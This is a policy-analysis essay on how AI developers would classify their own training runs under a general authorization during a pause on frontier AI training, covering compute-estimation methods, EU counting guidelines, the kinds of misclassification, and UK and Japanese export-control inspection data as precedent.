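# Self-classification errors and voluntary self-disclosure in class-based authorization of AI training

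## What a general authorization asks a developer to decide

A general authorization is a published permission for a class of activity. Anyone who meets its conditions may use it without individual approval. Governments issue such permissions when they want to control a technology but cannot examine every use in advance. Under a pause on frontier AI training, meaning a legal halt to the largest and most capable training runs, a general authorization would let developers continue smaller or safer runs. Each developer would classify its own run by judging whether it belonged to the permitted class. Some developers would misclassify their runs, either deliberately or because they were unsure how the rule applied.

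No government operates such a regime for AI training, although pauses and slowdowns entered ordinary policy debate in 2026. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *How to pace the US frontier*, which tentatively proposes domestic rules. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Most of this debate concerns the largest training runs, but a pause would also need rules for the far more numerous small ones.

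### Why a pause still permits some training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of a pause. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, and proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty classifies training runs by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires prior approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and requires no report, approval or monitoring for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

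The lowest band is left free partly for practical reasons. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in total in 2025 and which few individuals own, so a hobbyist training small models would not cross the line by accident. Models trained at that scale had also appeared innocuous, at least with the algorithms of 2025. The middle band is meant to let the treaty authority learn from approved runs how far algorithms had improved despite the ban. The authority could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, in some cases even for supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP.

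A total ban on training would end much useful work for little gain in safety, and inspectors would have to look for violations on very small machines. It would be simpler to state, though, because every training run would violate it.

### Individual licences and general authorizations

An individual licence is a permission granted to one applicant for one described activity after an official has reviewed it. The middle band in Scher and colleagues' treaty is a demanding example. Before the run starts, the authority receives the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Article IV of the treaty version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less strict. An official still has the file before training begins, but 30 days of silence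 from the authority counts as approval, unless it gives notice that it needs longer, which it may do as often as it likes.

A general authorization lets a developer proceed without prior review by an official. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design for building controls into AI hardware, makes a similar distinction. An authority could issue cryptographic licences for general classes of activity, such as very large runs, or approve each run individually. It could also leave a basic set of safe actions open at all times. The class licence goes to a developer that has passed some type of audit, so it is personal to the holder. A general authorization is closer to the always-open actions, because neither requires prior review.

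The authority would first publish a class with its limits and conditions. A developer would then compare its planned run with the class and reach a self-classification. If it concluded that the run fits, it would record its reasons, or enter the run in a register where the conditions require one, and start training. Once training had begun or ended, officials might carry out a post-hoc audit to check whether the authorization covered it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar order for controls on computing power in general, and compares it to tax, where the tax code comes first, then withholding from wages, and finally the audit of past statements.

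The records might take the form of "compute accounting", described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and outside verifiers check it. The operator then tries to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

Under a general authorization, the developer must supply the facts and also make the judgment that an official would make for an individual licence. That judgment may be difficult. Suppose a company wants to adapt an openly released language model from 2025 to read medical records, under a rule that borrows Scher and colleagues' definitions. It must estimate the compute of the training run, which is harder than it sounds. It must also recognize that any further training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training,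 for which the limit is 10^23 FLOP rather than 10^24. If the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, it must check that every technique it uses is on an approved list. Finally, it must decide whether a carve-out for "medical technology" covers a general language model used to read medical records, a question that no calculation can settle.

### Where the proposals draw the lines

These rules rely heavily on compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this as an advantage of compute, along with fairly authoritative methods of measuring it, but recommends against using compute alone because it has limited power to predict risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

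*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, while the other four focus on verification methods and leave the figure open. The strict limits, above which training is illegal, range from 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty to 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023).

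| Proposal | Training banned above | Lower band begins at | What a run in the lower band needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Report and written approval |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No lower band | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Registration, with approval for the most capable systems |

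Because the thresholds span a factor of a thousand, the proposals can treat the same model very differently. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would ban a run of that size, but on compute alone it falls below every threshold in the other three proposals. *Taking control* (2023) had already recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, then roughly the size of ChatGPT, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the 2025 thresholds. Scher and colleagues defend their low threshold as a cautious choice that leaves room for better algorithms, which make a given amount of compute go further each year.

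Koopmanschap and Barten describe the lower band as a licensing regime in Miotti and in Aguirre, and as a monitoring regime in Scher. These labels are somewhat misleading. Scher and colleagues' "monitored" runs need a signed approval, which amounts to an individual licence. Aguirre requires developers to register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, but bases prior approval on the system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before training, a system strong in none or one of these faces no requirement, a system strong in two must be registered, and a system strong in all three needs official approval of a safety and security plan. By his definitions, GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

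Aguirre's no-requirement tiers come close to a general authorization, but the developer would have to classify a model before it exists, based on abilities that nobody can confidently predict.

### What the proposals leave unregulated

None of the eight proposals contains worked-out rules on self-classification or on voluntary self-disclosure, in which a developer reports its own violation before the authority learns of it, in return for a lighter penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in all eight into categories such as approval before training, on-site inspectors, audits of declared runs and whistleblower protection, but neither self-classification nor self-disclosure has a category. Their analysis also stops at detection and leaves open what response should follow.

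Several proposals nonetheless rely on self-classification. In Scher and colleagues' free band, a developer that believes its run will stay under 10^22 FLOP tells nobody, so its own estimate stands unless someone later investigates. In the first phase of Aguirre's scheme, developers report "well-documented good-faith estimates" of their compute every quarter. A developer can also escape strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault) by supplying credible estimates that its model falls below a compute threshold. Aguirre's other exemptions, such as those for narrow or passive systems, require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal for US legislation, would require a licence to train above 10^25 FLOP, but new applications of a licensed model would get automatic approval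 if they are "substantially similar" to existing ones and bring no significant gain in capability. ControlAI does not specify who judges the similarity.

Mistakes receive even less attention. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and may let it resume only with the authority's approval. This duty falls on states, and the treaty article attaches no leniency to it. The definitions are harsher, because unauthorized development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer that miscounted in good faith therefore starts under the same presumption as one that set out to cheat. Applied to companies, this rule gives someone who finds an old error very little reason to disclose it, though it may be sensible between rival states.

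*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) is the closest proposal to audited self-classification. Under it, AI companies would sort their own computing into categories such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and third-party auditors would verify the result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using these disclosures to slow AI development. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They concede that their baseline method would fail against companies determined to game it, but argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. Both proposals concern shares of a company's total compute, so an auditor could confirm the shares without knowing whether a particular training run was lawful. Verification is weaker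 under existing approaches in the EU, the US and the UK, which rely on developers' own compute figures with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Two kinds of error

A misclassification is a self-classification that the regulator would reject if it had the full facts. A developer can treat a restricted run as permitted and train without applying for a licence, or treat a permitted run as restricted and apply for a licence it did not need.

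A needless application takes time, incurs fees and perhaps delays a useful product, but the official who receives it can correct the mistake by sending it back. An unlicensed run gives officials no application to review. By the time anyone examines it, the model may exist, and people can copy its weights, the numbers that make it work, much as they copy any other data. Scher and colleagues accept this limit in their own treaty. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them openly released, and the treaty does not try to prevent people from using those because it could not. They also argue that training must stop before a dangerous system exists, since afterwards governments would have to control its use as well.

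Let *p* be the chance that a run is restricted, *h* the harm if a restricted run goes ahead without a licence, and *c* the loss from a needless application. Going ahead has an expected loss of *p* × *h*, and applying has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c*, so it is better to apply whenever *p* exceeds *c* / (*c* + *h*). If the harm is 99 times the loss from a needless application, a developer should apply if it sees more than a 1% chance that its run is restricted. But most of the harm would fall on other people, while the developer bears the whole burden of the delay, so a developer that follows only its own interests will go ahead even when the chance is much higher.

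Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so an unlicensed run slightly over it probably does little damage. Too much caution is also a problem, because if developers applied for a licence in every doubtful case, the general authorization would save nobody any work.

### Why export control is the closest precedent

Export control has relied on self-classification for decades. Governments publish lists of sensitive goods and technologies, many defined by numerical performance limits. An exporter classifies its own product against the list and determines whether the destination and customer require an individual licence. Where a general licence covers the sale, the exporter ships on its own judgment, keeps records, and may be audited later. The exporter can make both errors described above. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the Wassenaar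 Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates its export-control lists, alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as a model for governing compute. Those treaties mostly concern what states declare to international inspectors, whereas export control leaves daily decisions to firms. Tax also relies on self-assessment, but a late payment with interest repairs most of the damage from a wrong return. An exporter cannot recall technical knowledge once a foreign buyer has learned it, nor can a developer recall a model once its weights have spread. Export authorities have also published penalties, audit results and figures on voluntary disclosures, which provide a record of how firms behave when they judge their own permissions; no such record exists for AI training.

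## How a training run ends up in the wrong class

A developer can misclassify a training run without meaning to break any rule. It may not realise that the run needs classifying, or it may miscount the compute, misread the rule, rely on a supplier's wrong figure or stretch an exemption. A correctly classified run may change after it starts and no longer fit its class. Some developers will also knowingly record a restricted run as permitted. Nobody can yet say how common each error would be in AI training, but Japanese data on the causes of export violations offer a rough comparison.

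Suppose that a general authorization covers training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin their ban, and that any larger run needs an individual licence.

### Runs that nobody classifies

A research team trains several hundred small copies of a new model, each with different settings, to find which settings work best. The team considers this an experiment that won't lead to a product, and nobody tells the compliance staff. But Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and their definition expressly includes large searches of this kind.

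Companies used to European law could easily assume that experimental training runs are exempt. The definition of general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A pause on training, however, would apply to the experiment itself.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one possible safeguard. Cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. This could alert a developer to a forgotten run on rented chips. It would not cover chips the developer owns, and a run spread over several cloud companies might trigger no warning at any of them.

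### Two ways to estimate compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The factor is 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

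The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips reach.

For a model with 30 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 10% below the limit. The hardware formula gives the same answer for 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, running for 25.7 days at 40% utilisation.

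So far the developer has counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of text. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If this takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^24, and the run needs a licence. A developer that stopped counting at the end of pre-training would put the run in the wrong class.

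Developers can also misapply the formulas. *D* is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. One worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Entering 61 billion would give an estimate 164 times too low. The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the full parameter count gives too high a figure, and the developer may apply for a licence it does not need.

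In the hardware formula, utilisation is usually the weak point, because the developer has to guess it before the run begins. If the chips in the example reached 45% instead of 40%, pre-training alone would take 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer can also use the wrong peak speed. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the figure of 989 × 10^12 is for 16-bit. Because the Commission wants all operations counted equally in any number format, a developer that trains in 8-bit but copies the 16-bit speed from the data sheet will report about half its true compute. A cloud company's billing records could confirm the chips and the hours, but not the utilisation.

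### What counts as training

Even with a correct formula, a developer must know which computations to put into it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) found only two public guidelines on the subject, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the other a draft by the European Commission. The Commission adopted the final version of its draft on 18 July 2025 and still listed that text on its website in May 2026. These guidelines interpret AI Act rules that became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

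Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward this threshold. Suppose the developer in the example drops reinforcement learning, so its run uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP and has room for only 10^23 more. Any one of the following items could then decide the run's class, depending on the counting rule.

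| Other computation | Size (FLOP) | Total if it counts | Would it count under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
| An earlier run that failed | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.05 × 10^24 | Probably not, unless the new run reuses its weights |
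| Training a larger model to act as a teacher | 3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Earlier training of a model whose weights the run starts from | 4 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

Synthetic data is text that another model writes for use in training. In the table, a model with 50 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 500 billion. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If only the kept text counted, the total would be a quarter of that, and the run would stay within the authorization at 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission counts the discarded text because the developer needed all of it to find the best part. But it excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore move its run into the permitted class by publishing the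 data, without changing the model.

Under the guidelines, developers need not count compute that helped only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. Abandoned training runs seem to qualify, although the guidelines do not list them. Developers also need not count compute for evaluations or for the auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, because any exclusion gives the developer a reason to relabel its work.

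They are especially worried about distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made its V3 model partly by distilling its R1 model, yet the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the training of R1. The Commission's draft counted teacher models, but the final text does not. Under a pause, a new teacher of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would itself need a licence, which would limit the damage from this exclusion but leave a gap for teachers that existed before the pause.

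The Commission treats fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, differently depending on who does it. If the original developer adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning to its model of 9 × 10^23, the Commission considers the result the same model and adds the compute together. If another company does the same work, it normally takes on a provider's duties only when its own training exceeds a third of the original compute, here 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so this company would normally have none. Scher and colleagues would forbid the same work on any model that predates their treaty, because 2 × 10^23 FLOP is twice their limit for post-training.

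### The margin of error

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method, so long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. This margin is sensible for an estimate made before training, but it is wide compared with the gap between a close case and the threshold. A reported 9 × 10^23 FLOP could mean a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^23 to 1.17 × 10^24, a range that includes the example's true total of 1.1 × 10^24.

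The margin does not raise the limit by 30%. A developer that already plans the reinforcement learning cannot honestly give 9 × 10^23 as its best estimate of the total, because it knows the figure is incomplete. A general authorization that borrowed this margin would also have to specify what happens when an honest estimate below the limit turns out to be wrong. A cautious developer could avoid the question by going ahead only when its estimate was below about 7.7 × 10^23, since the total would then stay within 10^24 even with a 30% overrun.

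### Misreading the rule

Some errors could remain even if a developer counted its compute perfectly. Scher and colleagues' treaty describes pre-training and post-training as separate training runs, with a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so it is unclear whether a developer should add them together. If it should, the example totals 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and exceeds the main limit. Otherwise, the pre-training is below the main limit, but the reinforcement learning is a post-training run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds the lower limit. The treaty's notes say that the lower limit is meant for models created before the treaty, so a developer that relied on them could conclude that neither stage is banned. It is also unclear whether generating synthetic data counts, since the definition covers computation that optimises parameters and does not mention writing the training text.

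The European guidelines can also cause errors because they use "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^25 FLOP test, it means the cumulative total, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. For models without systemic risk, it means only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This narrower figure is compared with 10^23 FLOP, the level at which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose. The July 2025 text refers readers to paragraph 115 for the definition, but it is in paragraph 118.

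Rules also change between drafts. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, records that the Commission's spring 2025 working paper proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for a general-purpose model. The final threshold was ten times higher. A developer that built its compliance spreadsheet from the draft and never updated it would have the wrong threshold as well as the wrong rule on teacher models.

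### Trusting another party's classification

Many developers start from a model that another company trained and must rely on that company's figures for training compute. Suppose a supplier states that its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but doesn't mention another 5 × 10^23 used to generate private synthetic data. A startup adds 3 × 10^23 of its own and records a total of 9 × 10^23. Under a rule that counts all of this compute, the total is 1.4 × 10^24. The startup's arithmetic is correct, and it has no easy way to discover the supplier's omission.

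The Commission provides a fallback for companies that do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. They compare their own training compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and with a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. A company that spends 10^24 FLOP on changing somebody else's model is well below the first threshold but thirty times above the second. Which threshold it uses depends entirely on how the original developer classified its model, so if that classification was wrong, the company's will be wrong too.

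Casper and colleagues recommend itemised accounts that describe each activity, show the calculation and justify every estimate and exemption. If such an account came with the model, the startup could at least see that synthetic data was missing.

### Stretched exemptions

An exemption usually depends on a run's purpose, and a developer can nearly always describe that purpose in more than one way. A carmaker's vision system trained to recognise pedestrians plainly fits Scher and colleagues' carve-out for self-driving vehicles. The carmaker might then train a large language model on general web text so that the car can reason about unusual traffic. It may sincerely consider this self-driving work, but the result is a general language model.

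Safety work raises the same difficulty. Casper and colleagues want developers to be able to exclude from the count activities that serve only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that counting does not discourage this work. They accept that the line is hard to draw and that some companies present ordinary capability work as safety work, so they would require a justification that an auditor can examine.

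The Commission classifies narrow models by their abilities and relies less on the developer's description. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. If it also turned out to answer questions and write code, it might lose the exception.

### Runs that change after they start

A classification describes a plan, and developers revise their plans as training goes on. If the model in the example is still improving after 5 trillion tokens, its developer may decide to train on a sixth trillion. This raises the compute to 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP and takes the run out of the permitted class, with no obvious event to mark the change. An unplanned round of reinforcement learning has the same effect.

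Under Scher and colleagues' system of approval, officials would approve a set of small changes in advance, and developers would report any that they made. A general authorization involves no individual approval to amend, so the developer must notice changes on its own. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. A simple way to follow this advice would be to stop at a set fraction of the limit and classify the run again.

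A run can also end up in the wrong class because the rule changes, so a run that was lawful one day could need a licence the next. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body may change the compute limits immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lasts for thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approves it for longer.

### Knowingly false classifications

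A dishonest developer can produce almost any of these errors on purpose. It can report 25% utilisation when it logged 45%, call capability training safety research, or divide one run among several companies so that each part stays below the limit. Casper and colleagues describe a subtler method, which exploits their own proposal to exempt openly available models from the count. They propose the exemption because everyone can use such models and the models' records are often poor, but a developer could release a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. They suggest regulators might still count anything the same developer released in the six months or so before the new project began.

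The compute figure alone will rarely show whether an error was deliberate. A reported utilisation of 25% may be a lie or an old number left in a spreadsheet. Internal logs and messages are better evidence, especially if the engineers used a different estimate from the one in the compliance record.

### Quantity, purpose and capability

How often developers make these errors will depend partly on the type of boundary the authorization uses. A limit on quantity, such as 10^24 FLOP, is the easiest to apply in advance. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But the counting problems above show that some of these disputes return when people have to decide what counts toward the limit.

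| Boundary | What can be checked before training | What can be checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Planned compute, within a margin of error | Actual compute, from logs and billing records |
| Purpose | The stated aim, compared with the data and code | How people use the model |
| Expected capability | A forecast only | What the model does in tests |

A limit on quantity has a different weakness, because a developer can classify its run correctly and still produce a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold remain safe. MIRI, in a post explaining its choice of limits, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could after two years match one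 that would have needed 9 × 10^24. Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and the training total doesn't include that computation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that this might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26.

A boundary based on expected capability would address the danger directly, but MIRI explains that it is very hard to use. Developers can predict a larger model's prediction error from small experiments, provided the algorithms and data stay the same, but they cannot infer from that error whether the model will be able to design a weapon or carry out AI research. A developer could make a careful forecast and learn only after training that its run had never qualified for its class. A boundary based on purpose can be partly checked, since officials can compare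 the stated aim with the training data, but nobody can confirm in advance what people will do with the model.

Classification under the AI Act depends on both training compute and capability. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the developer may try to rebut that presumption with forecast or actual test results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A general authorization could use the compute estimate to decide whether a run may begin and require capability tests before the model is released. The developer would then have to classify its work once before the model exists and again afterward.

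## How often exporters misjudge their own permissions

In 2025, British inspectors found serious failings at about a quarter of the exporters they checked for the first time. In Japan, the figure was about one in ten among inspected firms, most of which had filed a compliance programme with the government. Both rates count firms rather than decisions, and many of the failings were not misjudged permissions. Customs authorities come closer to measuring errors per decision, but their figures cover import declarations, where a wrong classification usually costs the government some duty.

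### British inspections of open-licence holders

The UK's open general export licences are general authorizations that any exporter can use after registering. An open individual licence also covers many shipments, but the government issues it to one exporter. Inspectors from the Export Control Joint Unit, the government's licensing body, check the records of exporters that hold either type. They also inspect holders of brokering licences and of standard individual licences that involve electronic transfers. The published results combine all these groups.

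Inspectors choose among four grades, which the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines as follows.

| Grade | What the inspector found |
|---|---|
| Compliant | All documents in order |
| Generally compliant | Minor errors, such as typing mistakes, in customers' undertakings or licence references |
| Not fully compliant | Repeated minor errors, a substantive error in one of several shipments, or the wrong licence quoted when the exporter held another that allowed the export |
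| Non-compliant | Significant errors, such as misuse of a licence, goods or destinations it did not permit, or a missing approval or undertaking |

First-time checks are for new licence holders, and routine checks recur at intervals that depend on risk. Inspectors also aim to revisit an exporter within six to eight months of finding it non-compliant.

| Type of check | Year | Compliant | Generally compliant | Not fully compliant | Non-compliant |
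|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time | 2025 | 33% (26) | 22% (17) | 21% (16) | 24% (19) |
| First-time | 2024 | 29% (15) | 25% (13) | 24% (12) | 22% (11) |
| First-time | 2023 | 36% (17) | 34% (16) | 15% (7) | 15% (7) |
| Routine | 2025 | 37% (82) | 27% (60) | 19% (42) | 18% (40) |
| Routine | 2024 | 31% (52) | 20% (34) | 28% (47) | 20% (33) |
| Routine | 2023 | 33% (53) | 30% (48) | 16% (25) | 22% (35) |
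| Revisit | 2025 | 63% (38) | 15% (9) | 13% (8) | 8% (5) |
| Revisit | 2024 | 66% (29) | 11% (5) | 11% (5) | 11% (5) |
| Revisit | 2023 | 75% (27) | 17% (6) | 6% (2) | 3% (1) |

The most relevant row for a new authorization is the first, because every AI developer would be a first-time user. It rests on only 78 checks. A standard way to express the uncertainty is to collect every true rate *r* that could plausibly have produced the observed share *p* in a sample of *n*:

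|*p* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

With 19 of the 78 exporters non-compliant, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 35%. That formula is meant for a random sample of all new licence holders, which the 78 were not, so the interval reflects sampling error but not any bias in how inspectors chose whom to visit.

The small numbers also make the trend hard to read. The non-compliant share of first-time checks rose from 15% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, but with groups of 47 and 78, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed. Over all three years, 37 of 176 new exporters were non-compliant, or 21%, with an interval of 16% to 28%.

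Experience seems to help only modestly, since 18% to 22% of routine checks also ended in the lowest grade. Revisits went much better, probably in part because of the warning letter and the prospect of another inspection, but firms selected for one bad result will often do better the next time anyway. Some of these firms may also have had fewer chances to make errors, because officials advised exporters to surrender licences that did not cover their goods.

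The government gives five broad reasons for non-compliant results in 2025: no valid undertaking from the customer, a destination outside the licence, goods outside the licence, no valid approval from the Ministry of Defence, and no valid export licence at all. An exporter that ships to a destination outside its licence has misjudged its permission, but one that forgot to collect an undertaking may have chosen the right licence and skipped a step. The 24% therefore includes some procedural failures, though the government does not publish how often each reason occurred. The figure also leaves out some misjudgments, because a substantive error in a single shipment falls into the grade above.

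### Japanese inspections

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) grants bulk licences, each of which lets a firm make many exports without applying separately for each one. Since 2005, METI has required firms seeking most types of bulk licence to have and carry out a compliance programme (internal rules, staff, training and audits for obeying export controls). About 1,200 firms had programmes on file in fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025).

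METI inspected 86 firms that year, 82 of them with a programme on file. According to METI's summary of the inspections, *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について* (2025), 19 firms (22%) had no findings, 58 (67%) received a request for correction and 9 (11%) had a serious finding. A request for correction means the firm was following its programme but doing something inadequately. A serious finding means a breach of the law, a false statement to METI, or a part of the programme that the firm was not carrying out at all.

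Inspectors can fault a Japanese firm even if it has not exported anything unlawfully. They criticised firms for leaving directors out of training and for failing to audit their own export-control departments. Of the 218 serious findings and requests for correction, 24 concerned classification and 22 the use of bulk licences. In one typical case, a firm accepted a manufacturer's statement that a product was uncontrolled but did not obtain the reasons, then reused the statement without checking whether the product or the law had changed. Another firm sent faulty goods back abroad without classifying them.

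The previous year's results were similar. In METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について* (2024), 21% of the 100 firms inspected in fiscal 2023 had no findings and 13% had serious ones. In fiscal 2022, however, 46% of 54 firms had no findings and only one firm (2%) had a serious one. Conduct probably did not worsen that much in a year. It seems more likely that METI changed which firms it inspected or how strictly it graded them. New firms alone cannot explain the difference, because 74% of previously inspected firms had findings in fiscal 2023, compared with 54% of all firms the year before.

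METI considers its inspections effective because previously inspected firms do better. In fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined, 32 of 35 firms inspected for the first time had findings, compared with 114 of 151 inspected before. But the first-time firms also tended to be smaller. In fiscal 2023, 20 of the 27 first-time firms had 300 employees or fewer, compared with 21 of the 73 others, and small firms had more findings overall.

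### What went wrong in Japanese violations

METI separately analyses illegal exports, regardless of who discovered them. *外為法違反事案の分析結果について* (2025) covers cases METI decided in fiscal 2024, and its 2024 report of the same title covers fiscal 2023. Officials classified each case by its main cause, although many had several causes.

| Main cause | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Never classified the item, or assumed it was uncontrolled | 21% | 32% |
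| Misjudged the classification or misread the law | 30% | 15% |
| Trusted another party's wrong classification | 18% | 5% |
| **All classification errors** | **70%** | **52%** |
| No rules or organisation for export control | 9% | 19% |
| Unaware of the law or knew too little about it | 9% | 9% |
| Faulty or neglected control system | 3% | 8% |
| Misapplied an exemption from licensing | no such category | 9% |
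| Misapplied a licence | 3% | 1% |
| Error at shipment or declaration | 3% | 0% |
| Intent | 3% | 2% |

In fiscal 2024, the largest single cause was failure to classify the item properly. One exporter replaced a discontinued product with a different model and assumed the new one was also uncontrolled because it performed about as well. Among those that did attempt a classification, one checked its product against only one entry in the control list when two applied. Another classified its product correctly but kept shipping without a licence after the law changed.

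The exemptions resemble a general authorization most closely, because an exporter that meets the conditions needs no licence. One exempts exports below a certain value, and this limit applies to the whole contract. An exporter with a contract above the limit split the goods into shipments that were each below it, and wrongly believed that the exemption covered them. Another exporter used the exemption for repaired goods after improving their performance during the repair, although the exemption requires the specifications to stay the same. Both exporters applied a simple condition to the wrong thing, as a developer might by comparing each stage of training with a limit meant for the total.

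METI does not publish the number of cases, but the percentages in its breakdowns fit 33 cases in fiscal 2023 and 80 in fiscal 2024. If those totals are right, the 2% attributed to intent amounts to two cases, and the fall in classification errors from 70% to 52% of cases could easily be chance. Most of the increase in cases would come from those discovered by customs officers, which would have risen from 14 to 47. More checking by customs could explain such a rise without any change in how often exporters broke the rules.

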